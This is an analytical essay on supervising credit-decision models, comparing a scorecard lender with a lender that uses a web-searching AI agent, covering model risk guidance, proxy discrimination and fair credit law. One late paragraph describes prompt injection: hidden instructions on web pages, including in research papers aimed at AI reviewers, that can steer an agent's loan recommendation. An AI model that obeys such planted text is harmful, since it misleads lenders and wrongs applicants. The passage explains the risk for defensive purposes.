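Validation usually happens before a model is first used, although the agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use the model earlier if it adds controls such as limits on use. As part of validation, a validator checks the model's conceptual soundness by examining and documenting its design, including its assumptions and choice of data. For lender A, the validator would ask why time with the current employer should predict repayment, and whether the points rise with it as expected. For models whose theory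 is hard to assess, the agencies suggest that measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model may be more practical.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose lender A made 500 loans to people whose scores implied an 8% chance of default. It should expect about 40 defaults. If the loans were independent, the standard deviation would be √(500 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 6, so 62 defaults would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The lender would then consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. Loans are not fully independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. The validator would have to check for such a shared cause before blaming the model.

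After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still suits its customers and the market. Many lenders use a measure called the population stability index, which compares the spread of applicants across the bands of an input at two dates:

PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Suppose that when lender A built its scorecard, 50% of applicants used less than 30% of their available credit, 30% used between 30% and 60%, and 20% used more. Now the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The three bands add about 0.022, 0 and 0.041 to the population stability index, which totals 0.063. Analysts commonly treat anything under 0.1 as a small shift, so lender A would carry on and check again later.

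The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand each one's risks. It documents recommendations, responses and exceptions. Models and data bought from vendors go through the same process, even if the vendor refuses to share its code.

### Effective challenge

A model should be subject throughout its life to what the agencies call "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The experts need the technical knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get their objections acted on. A validator who can write a critical memo but cannot stop or alter the model does not provide effective challenge.

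This part of the guidance comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. It also gives a bank a reason to keep its input list short, because somebody has to defend every input to a skeptical colleague.

Validation is still a review inside the bank. The agencies acknowledge that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but say that the quality of validation depends on its rigor, whatever the bank's organizational structure. Applicants do not take part, and their interests are not the main concern. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and suggests measuring a model's exposure by, for example, the size of the portfolio it affects. A wrongful refusal costs lender A a little interest income. It also never appears in the outcomes analysis, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay or default on. A validator who follows the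 guidance conscientiously could therefore have little reason to look for such cases.

### Where the review depends on a list

Lender B could easily complete some of these steps for its agent. It can write a statement of purpose, add the agent to its inventory, and compare the agent's recommendations with later repayments, since that requires only decisions and results. The comparison would be cruder than lender A's, because the agent recommends approval or refusal without estimating a probability. It might also come too late, if the supplier has replaced the language model by the time the loans mature.

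Data selection and conceptual soundness are much harder to check in advance. Lender B's agent has no predefined columns in which a validator could count missing values. Nobody can ask beforehand whether a relative's fundraising page should affect a loan decision if nobody expects the agent to find one. The guidance treats purchased data as a third-party product that the bank should understand and validate. Every website lender B's agent opens is third-party data, and the agent uses it before a person can review it.

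Monitoring has a similar gap. The stability index requires the same input, divided into the same bands, at both dates. Lender B could instead count how often its agent relies on court records, and a jump from 5% of cases to 20% would be worth investigating. The count would show a change in the agent's behavior, but not whether the records concerned the right people.

Effective challenge can adapt to a searching agent better than the other steps can. A reviewer could invent 200 applicants who each share a name with someone who has an unpaid judgment, and count how often the agent wrongly attributes the judgment to the applicant. If it did so 12 times, the error rate would be 6% and the lender would have a good reason to delay the launch. But the reviewer would first have to think of testing for shared names. With lender A's scorecard, a reviewer can ask the same questions about all six inputs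 and be finished. Tests of a searching agent have no such endpoint, so the reviewer has to judge when they have covered enough kinds of mistake.

### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex." The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software that does not draw on such theory.

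Lender A's scorecard probably falls within the definition because its points come from a logistic regression, which rests on statistical theory. A bank could still argue that adding up points for six inputs is just arithmetic and therefore not complex. Lender B's agent fits the definition less well because it produces a recommendation in words, and the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in any case because the technology is new and changing fast. The guidance therefore more clearly covers Lender A, whose system is easier to review.

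The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks whose use of models is unusually heavy or complex may find it relevant too. On the same day, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, the kind of system lender A uses.

The agencies also state that failing to comply with the guidance will not by itself bring supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. According to *FinReg Focus*, a newsletter from the consultancy Forvis Mazars, a new OCC and FDIC rule requires examiners to rely on objective facts and explain the basis for any finding that a practice is unsafe or unsound.

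How much freedom this gives banks is open to dispute. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite its label as guidance. The piece treats this as a warning that supervisors can fully expect banks to follow guidance. The legal point is weaker than it sounds, because the Act mainly requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and its definition of a rule can include policy statements that bind no one.

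The piece is more convincing when it predicts that, in practice, examiners will keep asking banks how they test, monitor and challenge their agents. Quartz (2026) reported that examiners were already extending their established tools for model risk, vendors and consumer protection to cover AI, and were asking banks, for example, which staff had the power to step in when a system failed. A bank examined this way still has to answer questions, but with less idea of what a good answer would be.

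The agencies knew they had left a gap, and in April they said they planned to issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI, "in the near future." Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note from May, described the request as still planned. It also quoted an OCC report that listed lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI.

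### Approving a purpose instead

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that covers what SR 26-2 had left out. Its term for AI, "super intelligence", follows an executive order. The term can include even a simple rule-based agent and does not imply exceeding human ability. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and credit decisions are the first example it lists.

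The OCC groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency the bank has given it and by the degree of human oversight, all of which matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

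Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains what "permitted use" involves. Before launch, and again after any material change, a bank may document:

- what the system is for and what it is not for
- who or what can set it running
- which data and systems it may access
- what actions it could take
- when a person has to review its work or suspend it

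A bank would then assess the risk of that particular use, considering factors such as whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers, how well the bank can explain it and how wide the system's permissions are. This covers the effects on applicants more clearly than SR 26-2 does, since a wrongful refusal seriously affects a customer even when it barely affects the bank.

Under data governance, Morrison Foerster lists quality, lineage (where data came from and what happened to it), representativeness, access and retention. A bank may apply these to material the system creates as it works, such as prompts, outputs and logs, as well as to the data the bank supplies. For lender B, that material would include the agent's search queries and its notes on what it found. A conventional scorecard produces little comparable material.

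The range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing can vary with the importance of the use. The OCC places testing under assurance, with documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. The stated aim of this group is to provide evidence that controls continue to work. An auditor could have good evidence that lender B's access controls worked all year and still not know why the agent refused one applicant in March.

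The framework imposes no duties on banks and uses the word "may" throughout. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance anyway. That is plausible, since a bank's staff would rather have a document ready than explain to an examiner why they don't. But a bank that lets its agent use an unapproved source has broken only its own policy, whereas a California insurer that uses an unapproved factor has broken the law.

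State supervisors have done something similar. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and they also oversee nonbank lenders, which the federal guidance on models does not cover. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes more concrete expectations for how banks and nonbank lenders document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. If lender B is an online lender without a bank charter, a state examiner may be the only person who ever asks for its documents.

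### How much a permission can settle

Suppose lender B writes a permitted-use document for its AI agent. The agent may recommend approving or refusing personal loans of up to $25,000. It may read the applicant's credit report, verified pay records and county court records. It may not contact anyone or order further credit reports, and a loan officer must review every refusal.

This would have helped the applicant because the agent could not have read the news story about layoffs or the fundraising page, and a named person at the lender would have been accountable for letting it see court records. The limits on actions would also prevent harms that a list of inputs does not address. For example, ordering a credit report for a loan application generally leaves an inquiry on the applicant's file, and recent applications are one of lender A's six inputs. An agent that ordered reports freely could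 lower the applicant's score at the next lender.

The unpaid judgment would still have gone into the recommendation, because the agent found it in a permitted source. Approving a source such as "county court records" is a much looser decision than approving an input. To put unpaid judgments on its scorecard, lender A would have to decide how old a judgment can be, how many points to deduct for it and how closely the record must match the applicant, and those decisions would apply to every applicant. Lender B's document leaves these decisions to the agent, which might make them differently for the next applicant.

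How tightly a permission limits the agent depends on how the bank writes it. A bank could permit only six named fields, which would amount to an approved list. It could also permit "public information relevant to creditworthiness," which would exclude almost nothing and leave the agent to decide what is relevant. The OCC's framework accommodates both. An examiner who knows that lender B has documented its agent's permitted data still has to read the document to see how specific it is.

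A lender can also approve rules for when an agent may use an item it retrieves, without knowing what the agent will find. In 2017, for example, the three national credit bureaus began to require a name, an address and either a date of birth or a Social Security number before they would attach a court record to someone's credit file. Few court judgments included that much identifying information, so civil judgments almost entirely disappeared from credit reports. The same rule would have required lender B's agent to disregard the $3,100 judgment, because the agent had found a matching name but no address.

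## Whether approved inputs keep out forbidden grounds

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that race, sex and marital status are not among lender A's six approved inputs. Lenders cite such facts in their defense. In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender," as the law professor Talia Gillis recounts in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

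The defense assumes that people can tell legitimate inputs from illegitimate ones and that a model can use only what it is given. If both assumptions are true, a lender that gives its model only approved inputs has kept forbidden grounds out of the decision.

Lender A's scorecard can use only its six inputs, but an input can reveal more than the fact it is named for. An applicant whose oldest credit account dates back 45 years is almost certainly over 60, although lender A never asks for anyone's age. The defense therefore depends on a stronger claim, that a model can use only the facts people had in mind when they approved its inputs.

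### Two ways to draw up the list

An input that carries information about a protected characteristic is a proxy for it. Nearly every input does this to some degree, so lawyers have looked for a narrower definition of an objectionable proxy. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two law professors who study insurance, define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the company at least partly because it harms that group. Prince's presentation to insurance legislators, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gives two examples. A life insurer might find that certain Facebook "likes" predict early death because they reveal race. A car insurer might find that shopping at a men's clothing store predicts claims because it reveals gender.

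A law that bans particular inputs handles these cases badly, because nobody would think to ban the clothing store in advance. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest, among other possible responses, limiting companies to variables approved beforehand, as California already does with car insurers. They also suggest that a company might have to convince a regulator that an input has a causal connection to the outcome. An insurer could plausibly argue that hard braking causes crashes, but it is difficult to see how it could argue the same about buying a shirt.

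Causal stories are easy to invent, though, and Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) instead propose a statistical check called the input accountability test. They start from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which a prison set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison argued that the job required strength and that bigger people tend to be stronger. The US Supreme Court rejected this defense because the prison could have tested strength directly.

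Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the problem with six men and six women who apply for a job that requires a strength score of 60. All the men and none of the women meet a height requirement, but two of the men are too weak for the job and two of the women are strong enough. Height predicts strength in this group, but its mistakes all favor men. A muscle measurement that wrongly passed one man and one woman, and wrongly failed one of each, would make as many mistakes without favoring either sex.

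The test separates an input into a part that the target explains and a remainder. The target is whatever the decision-maker may legitimately look for, such as strength or the ability to repay:

input = c + α × target + remainder

A regression on past cases estimates the constant c and the slope α. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the input fails and the company must stop using it.

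This example applies the test to one of lender A's inputs, time with current employer. It uses eight invented past borrowers, each with a repayment score from 0 to 10 based on how an earlier loan turned out. The regression equation is predicted job length = 2 + 0.5 × repayment score.

| Borrower | Repayment score | Years with employer | Years predicted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
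| Man 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Man 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Man 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Woman 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Woman 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Woman 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Woman 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The men and women repaid equally well, and people who repaid better had generally been in their jobs longer. But the remainder averages 1 for the men and −1 for the women, and its correlation with sex is about 0.71. Career breaks could produce this pattern. A lender that required five years in the job would accept man 1, who repaid badly, and refuse woman 4, who repaid as well as anyone. Time with current employer therefore fails, even though it predicts repayment.

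An input can pass even if it leads to unequal results. If the men had repaid better and had stayed in their jobs longer only by as much as their repayment scores predicted, the remainder would not have correlated with sex, and lender A could have kept the input.

Dropping an input also discards any accurate information it provides about repayment. Some scholars, including Yang and Dobbie in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, prefer to separate the legitimate information from the rest. In one version, the modeler includes the protected characteristic when fitting the model, so that the other inputs no longer stand in for it, and then scores everyone using the characteristic's average value. Bartlett and colleagues object that the averaging adds errors, which can affect qualified members of the protected group.

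### How workable the test is

Running the test requires data on the protected characteristic. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so analysts often guess it from surnames and addresses. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* examined the standard guessing method in small-business lending and found that its errors shrank the measured racial gap in approval rates by 43%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like 5.7. The same kind of error could make a lender's input look more neutral than it is.

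The test also needs a good measure of the target. Lenders have no repayment record for applicants they refused, and the measure they have may be biased. *Algorithmic Accountability*, an earlier draft of the article by Bartlett and colleagues, cites an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how sick they were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. An input checked against such a measure could pass the test just because it shares the measure's bias.

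The draft also discusses a problem with large samples. With a million applicants, a correlation of 0.005 between the remainder and sex would be about five standard errors from zero, which is highly statistically significant but far too small to matter. A strict version of the test would therefore reject almost every input at a large lender. Gillis doubts that even the traditional credit inputs would pass. If they failed, a lender might be unable to tailor its decisions to individuals at all.

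Bartlett and colleagues are more optimistic. In slides that apply the test to finance, they call its results workable for firms and report that a measure of model fit fell slightly, from 0.108 to 0.1054. They also argue that US discrimination law has long accepted some loss of accuracy, and that a firm that loses a biased input has a reason to look for a better one. The prison could have designed a strength test, and lender A could replace job length with verified income over the past two years.

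Consumer lenders have less legal reason to run the test than when Bartlett and colleagues proposed it. They derived it from employment cases about practices with unequal effects, and Regulation B no longer has an effects test. Employers still have to consider claims about unequal effects, because Congress wrote them into the employment statute itself.

### What counts as a proxy

Both proposals depend on someone being able to recognize a bad input. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that the definition of a racial proxy is "far from obvious," and federal housing officials ran into the same difficulty. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a defense for lenders whose models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected characteristics. It never defined those terms, and it dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020.

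Gillis considers two definitions of a proxy. If a proxy is any input that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic, much of ordinary credit scoring is suspect, because income, wealth and credit history all differ by race. If a proxy is an input whose only useful information is about the protected characteristic, hardly any input qualifies. Even zip codes, the usual example of a proxy for race, contain information about local house prices, which affect whether people default on mortgages.

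*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much "proxy power" a variable may have. Regulators would then not need a yes-or-no definition of a proxy, but somebody would still have to set the caps and decide whether they apply to each input separately or to all inputs together.

The choice between separate and joint limits matters because inputs that reveal nothing forbidden individually can do so in combination. Suppose applicants belong to two ethnic groups. In each group, half rent and half own, and half pay mostly in cash and half mostly by card. But everyone in one group either rents and pays in cash or owns and pays by card, while everyone in the other either rents and pays by card or owns and pays in cash. Neither housing nor payment method alone predicts ethnicity, so both would pass a check of single inputs,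 but together they identify every applicant's group.

A scorecard could not exploit this pattern, because it adds points for housing to points for payment method, and the two groups would have the same average total however the lender set the points. A model built from decision trees could treat cash-paying renters differently from card-paying renters and separate the groups completely. Real data are never this tidy, but the example shows how the same list of approved inputs can be safer with a simple model than with a complex one.

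### A simulated lender that never sees race

Gillis tested input rules on a simulated mortgage lender, using a method that Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess first developed in *Big Data and Discrimination*. The lender's data came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which had collected unusually detailed information on about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990. Each application had around 40 variables covering the loan, the property and the applicant's finances, along with race, sex, age and marital status.

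The records show which applications lenders approved but not who later defaulted. Gillis therefore fitted a model of approval that excluded race, rescaled it to match published default rates, and used it to simulate who would default. The lender then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to 2,000 others.

Gillis removed age and marital status in turn and tried to predict each from the remaining variables. Accuracy is again the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Both figures are high given that the data were mostly ordinary mortgage variables and included no shopping records or social media.

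With race removed, the lender's model still predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white applicants. Gillis then also removed the ten variables most strongly correlated with race. The gap narrowed but did not close, and it narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables makes less varied predictions about everyone.

The results for age and marital status are the stronger evidence against relying on a list of approved inputs, because they show directly that those inputs contained the excluded trait. The persistent racial gap is harder to interpret. The model may have been reconstructing race from the remaining variables, or those variables may have measured real differences in finances between the groups. The gap could also come from the simulation. Gillis built the defaults from lenders' approval decisions, so if Boston lenders discriminated in 1990, some of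 that discrimination may have ended up in the "risk" the model was learning to predict.

Gillis also compared how well ordinary mortgage variables and zip-code areas predicted whether an applicant was Black. The article states that the mortgage variables were more accurate, but reports a score of 0.79 for them and 0.86 for the zip-code areas, which would mean the opposite. The two numbers may be swapped. Either way, a lender that removed zip codes but kept the mortgage variables would still have data that identified Black applicants far better than chance.

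A model that can infer a trait does not necessarily use it. A model trained to predict default can be expected to reconstruct a trait only if doing so improves the prediction, and Gillis distinguishes two ways that could happen. Race might help only because it stands in for something the lender cannot see, such as family wealth. Better data on wealth would then make race less useful, which could reduce the problem. Other traits may be directly relevant to repayment. An older borrower may die before repaying a long loan, and someone living on public assistance may have little prospect of a higher income. More data and better models would give a lender more ways to infer such a trait without making it any less useful.

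Leaving a trait out of a model can widen the gap between its predictions for different groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, people of equal ability default equally often, but discrimination in college admissions keeps some able minority applicants out. A model given college attendance but not race treats not attending as equally strong evidence of low ability for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of minority applicants. A model that is also given race can correct for this, which brings its predictions for the two groups closer together. Current law probably does not let a lender use race in this way, and the simulation does not imply that including race would always help.

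### What a list secures anyway

Gillis concludes that regulators should test a model's outcomes for discrimination instead of looking for it in the inputs. But the evidence against lists of approved inputs is weaker for short lists. The simulated lender had about 40 variables, and lender A has six. Six inputs can still reveal something about a person, as the 45-year-old credit account does, but they give a model much less to combine.

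Lender A can also control how the model uses such a clue. The earlier recommendation that a longer credit history should never raise an applicant's estimated risk also helps here. A model with that constraint can infer that someone with a 45-year-old account is over 60, but it cannot count the account's age against them. The lender can impose the constraint only because it knows which input to constrain.

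A list also reliably prevents the crudest discrimination. A loan officer who meets an applicant usually sees the person's sex and often their race, and nobody can prove afterwards that the officer ignored them. Gillis acknowledges that a lender can formally remove a trait from a model, and that a regulator can enforce the removal more easily if the lender has documented the inputs. A lender that wants to refuse women would have to find another way, and the attempt might leave evidence.

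Some reasons for excluding an input do not depend on whether a model could infer it. California could defend keeping credit history out of car insurance pricing even if credit history predicted claims well and revealed nothing about race. People may reasonably think that a missed credit card payment should not make driving more expensive. A public list is a way to make that decision openly, but it does not stop insurers from approximating the same information with other inputs, as they did with occupation.

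Lenders can also examine both inputs and outcomes, by removing an obvious proxy before launch and checking who is refused afterwards. US financial institutions have been legally required not to discriminate in lending for nearly 50 years, and have used algorithms for most of that time. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe lenders' compliance programs as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

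### A text box as an approved input

These arguments all concern inputs with a limited range of values. Approving free text is different, because how much a lender learns from it depends heavily on the model that reads it. An older program might search an applicant's statement of loan purpose for the word "car" or "wedding." A language model also picks up phrasing, dialect, references to places and events, and what the writer takes for granted.

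Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues measured this kind of inference in *Beyond Memorization* (2024). They asked language models to infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex, income, place of birth and relationship status, from 520 Reddit profiles averaging about eleven comments each. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, compared with 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 66% for the largest, so more capable models inferred more from the same text. Models could still infer personal attributes after an anonymization tool had removed explicit personal details. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

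Inference can also change a decision. Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), asked language models to judge hypothetical defendants from a short text each had supposedly written. The texts were in either African American English or standard American English, and nobody told the models the writers' race. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others, although the texts had nothing to do with any crime.

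The effect does not always run in the same direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had commercial and open models screen résumés. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex, in favor of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed in these. The models also inferred demographics from clues such as the colleges candidates had attended, which led to biased decisions. An employer that deleted names but approved "education" as an input would not have prevented that bias.

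None of these experiments involved loans, and one sentence about the purpose of a loan reveals less than eleven Reddit comments do. It may still reveal enough, as with the applicant who mentioned "a year of treatment." A more capable model could find similar facts in less obvious statements. A lender that switched to a newer language model could therefore start using additional facts about applicants without changing its list of approved inputs.

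The lender can limit this by narrowing the field. Suppose lender A replaces its text box with a menu of eight purposes, such as "consolidate debts" and "repair a car." The answer can then divide applicants into at most eight groups, so it carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A model can still learn which purposes are more common among women or older people, but once it has learned those patterns from enough data, a better model cannot extract anything more from the menu.

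The same limit applies to the whole scorecard. If lender A sorts each of its six inputs into five bands, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible profiles, and the model must treat everyone with the same profile alike. A profile can still reveal a good deal about some applicants, but there is a fixed limit to how much. Free text has no practical limit, since almost every applicant writes something different. Restricting a model to the inputs it is given therefore still offers some protection if people approve specific values, but very little if they approve a paragraph, a document or a bank statement that the model can use in any way.

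### The price for people with thin credit files

Narrow fields and short lists also exclude information that would help some applicants. When Gillis limited the simulated lender to a small set of traditional variables (income, debt-to-income ratio, and loan characteristics), its predictions became less accurate and clustered closer to the average.

This matters most to people with little or no credit history. One such applicant might have a 4% chance of default and another a 16% chance. A lender that cannot tell them apart treats both as a 10% risk. If it accepts risks up to 8%, it refuses both, and rent records that distinguished them would get the safer applicant a loan. If it accepts risks up to 12%, it approves both, and the same records would lead the lender to refuse the riskier applicant. More information helps people mainly when the lender would otherwise refuse them, and lenders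 that require a credit score refuse everyone without one.

According to the 2010 figures that Gillis cites, 11% of US adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had a record that a common scoring model could not score. In 2025 the CFPB corrected its 2010 estimate for the first group to 5.8% and estimated that the share had fallen to 2.7% by 2020. Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely than white consumers to be in each group, so a short list of approved inputs meant to prevent discrimination can reinforce an existing disadvantage.

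People who do have scores can face a milder version of the problem. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. The researchers included people whom mortgage lenders had rejected by looking at how those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. They traced most of the difference to the credit reports, which contained less useful information about minority or low-income applicants, and relatively little to how the scoring model used the reports. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

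Additional data can make a noticeable difference in lending. Upstart, an online lender, used education and employment history alongside traditional credit data. In 2019 the CFPB published a comparison in which Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Gillis also describes a study of an online furniture store in which simple facts about a customer's visit, such as the type of device, predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score.

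But the type of device someone owns is probably also related to their age and income, and a person's college can indicate their race. Inputs that make up for a thin credit file are often good proxies for forbidden grounds, because both uses depend on information about how a person lives. A regulator that rejects every such input protects people from being unfairly refused because of a proxy, but some of the same people may then be unfairly refused because their credit files are thin.

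A lender that uses only a short list of approved inputs probably gives up more accuracy as models improve, even if its scorecard works as well as it ever did. A better model can learn only so much from a nearly empty credit report, but it might learn a lot from two years of bank transactions or a folder of rent receipts, which older systems could not easily read. This is an inference, since the studies above compare different data, not models of different ability.

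Lenders could avoid much of this disadvantage by updating their lists of approved inputs. In 2019 FinRegLab tested cash-flow measures drawn from bank account data at several lenders. On their own, these measures generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores. Some are easy to define, so Lender A could add "average money left at the end of the month" and "overdrafts in the past year" to its scorecard, give each a reason code, and test both for bias before using them. But the scorecard would have no column for a former landlord's letter explaining that an applicant missed two rent payments because the building had flooded.

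## What is lost when a system chooses its own information

An AI agent could read the landlord's letter, look for news of the flood, and take both into account when judging the missed payments. Lender B gave its agent open access to public records and the web because a scorecard has no field for facts like these. The same access led the agent to an unpaid $3,100 court judgment against a person with the applicant's name. If that person was someone else, living on the other side of the county, the agent opened the wrong record, and this was only one of several points at which the search weakened accountability.

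### Choosing where to look

Lender B's agent first searched for the applicant's employer and found a local news story about layoffs at the warehouse. At lender A, a reviewer decided once, for all applicants, to ask how long they had been with their current employer. Lender B's agent decides what information to look for each time it makes a query. A review before the agent is used can cover how it generally searches, but not the query it will make about a particular applicant.

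Giving each applicant different queries and results also makes the ban on using forbidden grounds harder to enforce. An examiner who suspects discrimination usually looks for similar applicants whom the lender treated differently. Lender B could answer almost any such comparison by saying it knew different things about the two people. The examiner would then have to ask why the agent looked for those things, and test whether it asks different questions about different groups.

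Open search also brings in facts that a lender may not ask for. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's religion or plans to have children, but a fundraising page for a relative's medical bills might mention the family's church and a baby on the way. Lender A's scorecard has no field for these facts, but the agent's model would read them before making a recommendation, even though the agent arguably never asked for them.

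### Reading a namesake's record

Next, the agent searched county court records for the applicant's name. If 12 adults in the county share that name and are equally likely to be sued, a judgment under it has a 1 in 12 chance of being the applicant's. If two share it, the chance is 1 in 2. A court record does not show how many other people have the defendant's name, so the agent could not tell from it how weak the evidence was.

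These errors affect some groups more than others. In the 2000 census, a quarter of the Hispanic population shared 26 surnames, while white Americans' surnames were more varied. An agent that relies on name matches will probably attribute other people's debts to Hispanic applicants more often than to white applicants, even if it never considers ethnicity.

It is also hard to say whose mistake this was. The court clerk published a correct record, the search tool returned what the agent asked for, and the loan officer relied on a summary that mentioned a judgment. Lender B may therefore struggle to tell which supplier or employee should fix the problem.

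The applicant also has trouble correcting the error. The court has nothing to correct, because its record is accurate and only the match was wrong. Even if lender B fixes its file, the next lender's agent can find the same record and make the same mistake.

### Looking further

Because of the court judgment, the agent searched for a confirming address, found nothing conclusive, searched again, and reached the fundraising page. For an applicant with no namesake in the court records, the agent might have stopped after two searches instead of four.

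Extra searches can clear someone, but each one can also introduce an error. Suppose, as an invented example, that each search independently has a 5% chance of returning adverse information that is false or about someone else. The chance of at least one such result is about 10% after two searches and 64% after 20. A good agent might get better at telling people apart as it searches. If it doesn't, applicants whose first results were ambiguous are the most exposed to further mistakes, because the agent runs more searches on them.

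An adverse action notice names the factors that counted against the applicant, such as an unpaid judgment. It has no good way to report that the system looked for an address linking the judgment to the applicant and failed to find one, even though that failure was the best available reason to discard the judgment. No standard list of reasons includes being unable to confirm that a record belongs to the applicant.

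Each page the agent retrieves also gives someone a chance to influence it. The model receives its instructions and the pages as one sequence of text, and it can follow text on a page as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call an attempt to exploit this weakness prompt injection. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. A loan applicant could hide similar instructions on a personal website, and someone with a grudge could plant a damaging instruction on a page about the applicant.

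People can lie to lender A as well, but its scorecard limits the effect of a lie. Even a false claim to the highest income in the table would not have reversed the refusal. Planted text has no such limit, and if it works, it can also corrupt the reasons the agent gives, because the agent may repeat the planted claim as its own finding.

### Stopping and refusing

The agent stopped after the fundraising page, although nothing on that page showed whose judgment it was. When an agent stops searching can matter as much as what it finds. Suppose there are two favorable and two unfavorable facts about someone on the web, and an agent stops as soon as it has found two favorable or two unfavorable ones. If it finds the facts in random order, it will approve half the time and refuse half the time on the same evidence. Lender A avoids this problem because it reads all six inputs for everyone.

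Lender B's letter then gives two reasons, unstable employment and an unpaid judgment. Mentioning the judgment is useful, because the applicant knows of no such judgment and can say so. The employment reason is misleading, because the agent relied on a news story, but the applicant started the job a year ago and will assume that lender B objects to that. A letter from the employer confirming the start date would not help.

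The applicant will probably never hear about the fundraising page. If it affected the recommendation, the notice is incomplete, and only someone who knows what the agent read could tell. Regulation B requires lender B to state its reasons, but generally not where it got its information.

If the applicant complains six months later, the newspaper may have added a correction saying that the layoffs were at another site, and the family may have taken down the fundraising page. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 and 8% of pages from 2023 were no longer accessible by October 2023. The search tool may also rank results differently, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

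To reconstruct its decision, lender A has to keep six numbers and a table. Lender B would have to keep copies of the pages as its agent saw them, because running the search again might turn up quite different information.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate the use of information gathered about consumers. The Act covers consumer reports, which are communications from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life, for use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. *Sec. 1681a* of the U.S. Code defines a consumer reporting agency as one that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide reports to third parties. The national credit bureaus are the best-known examples.

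Lender B almost certainly does not become a consumer reporting agency by using its agent, because it gathers the information for its own use. The applicant's rights therefore depend on who searched for the court record, even if the record is the same.

| | A reporting agency supplies the judgment | Lender B's own agent finds the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" | The Act imposes no similar duty |
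| Old information | The agency generally may not report judgments more than seven years old | The Act sets no age limit |
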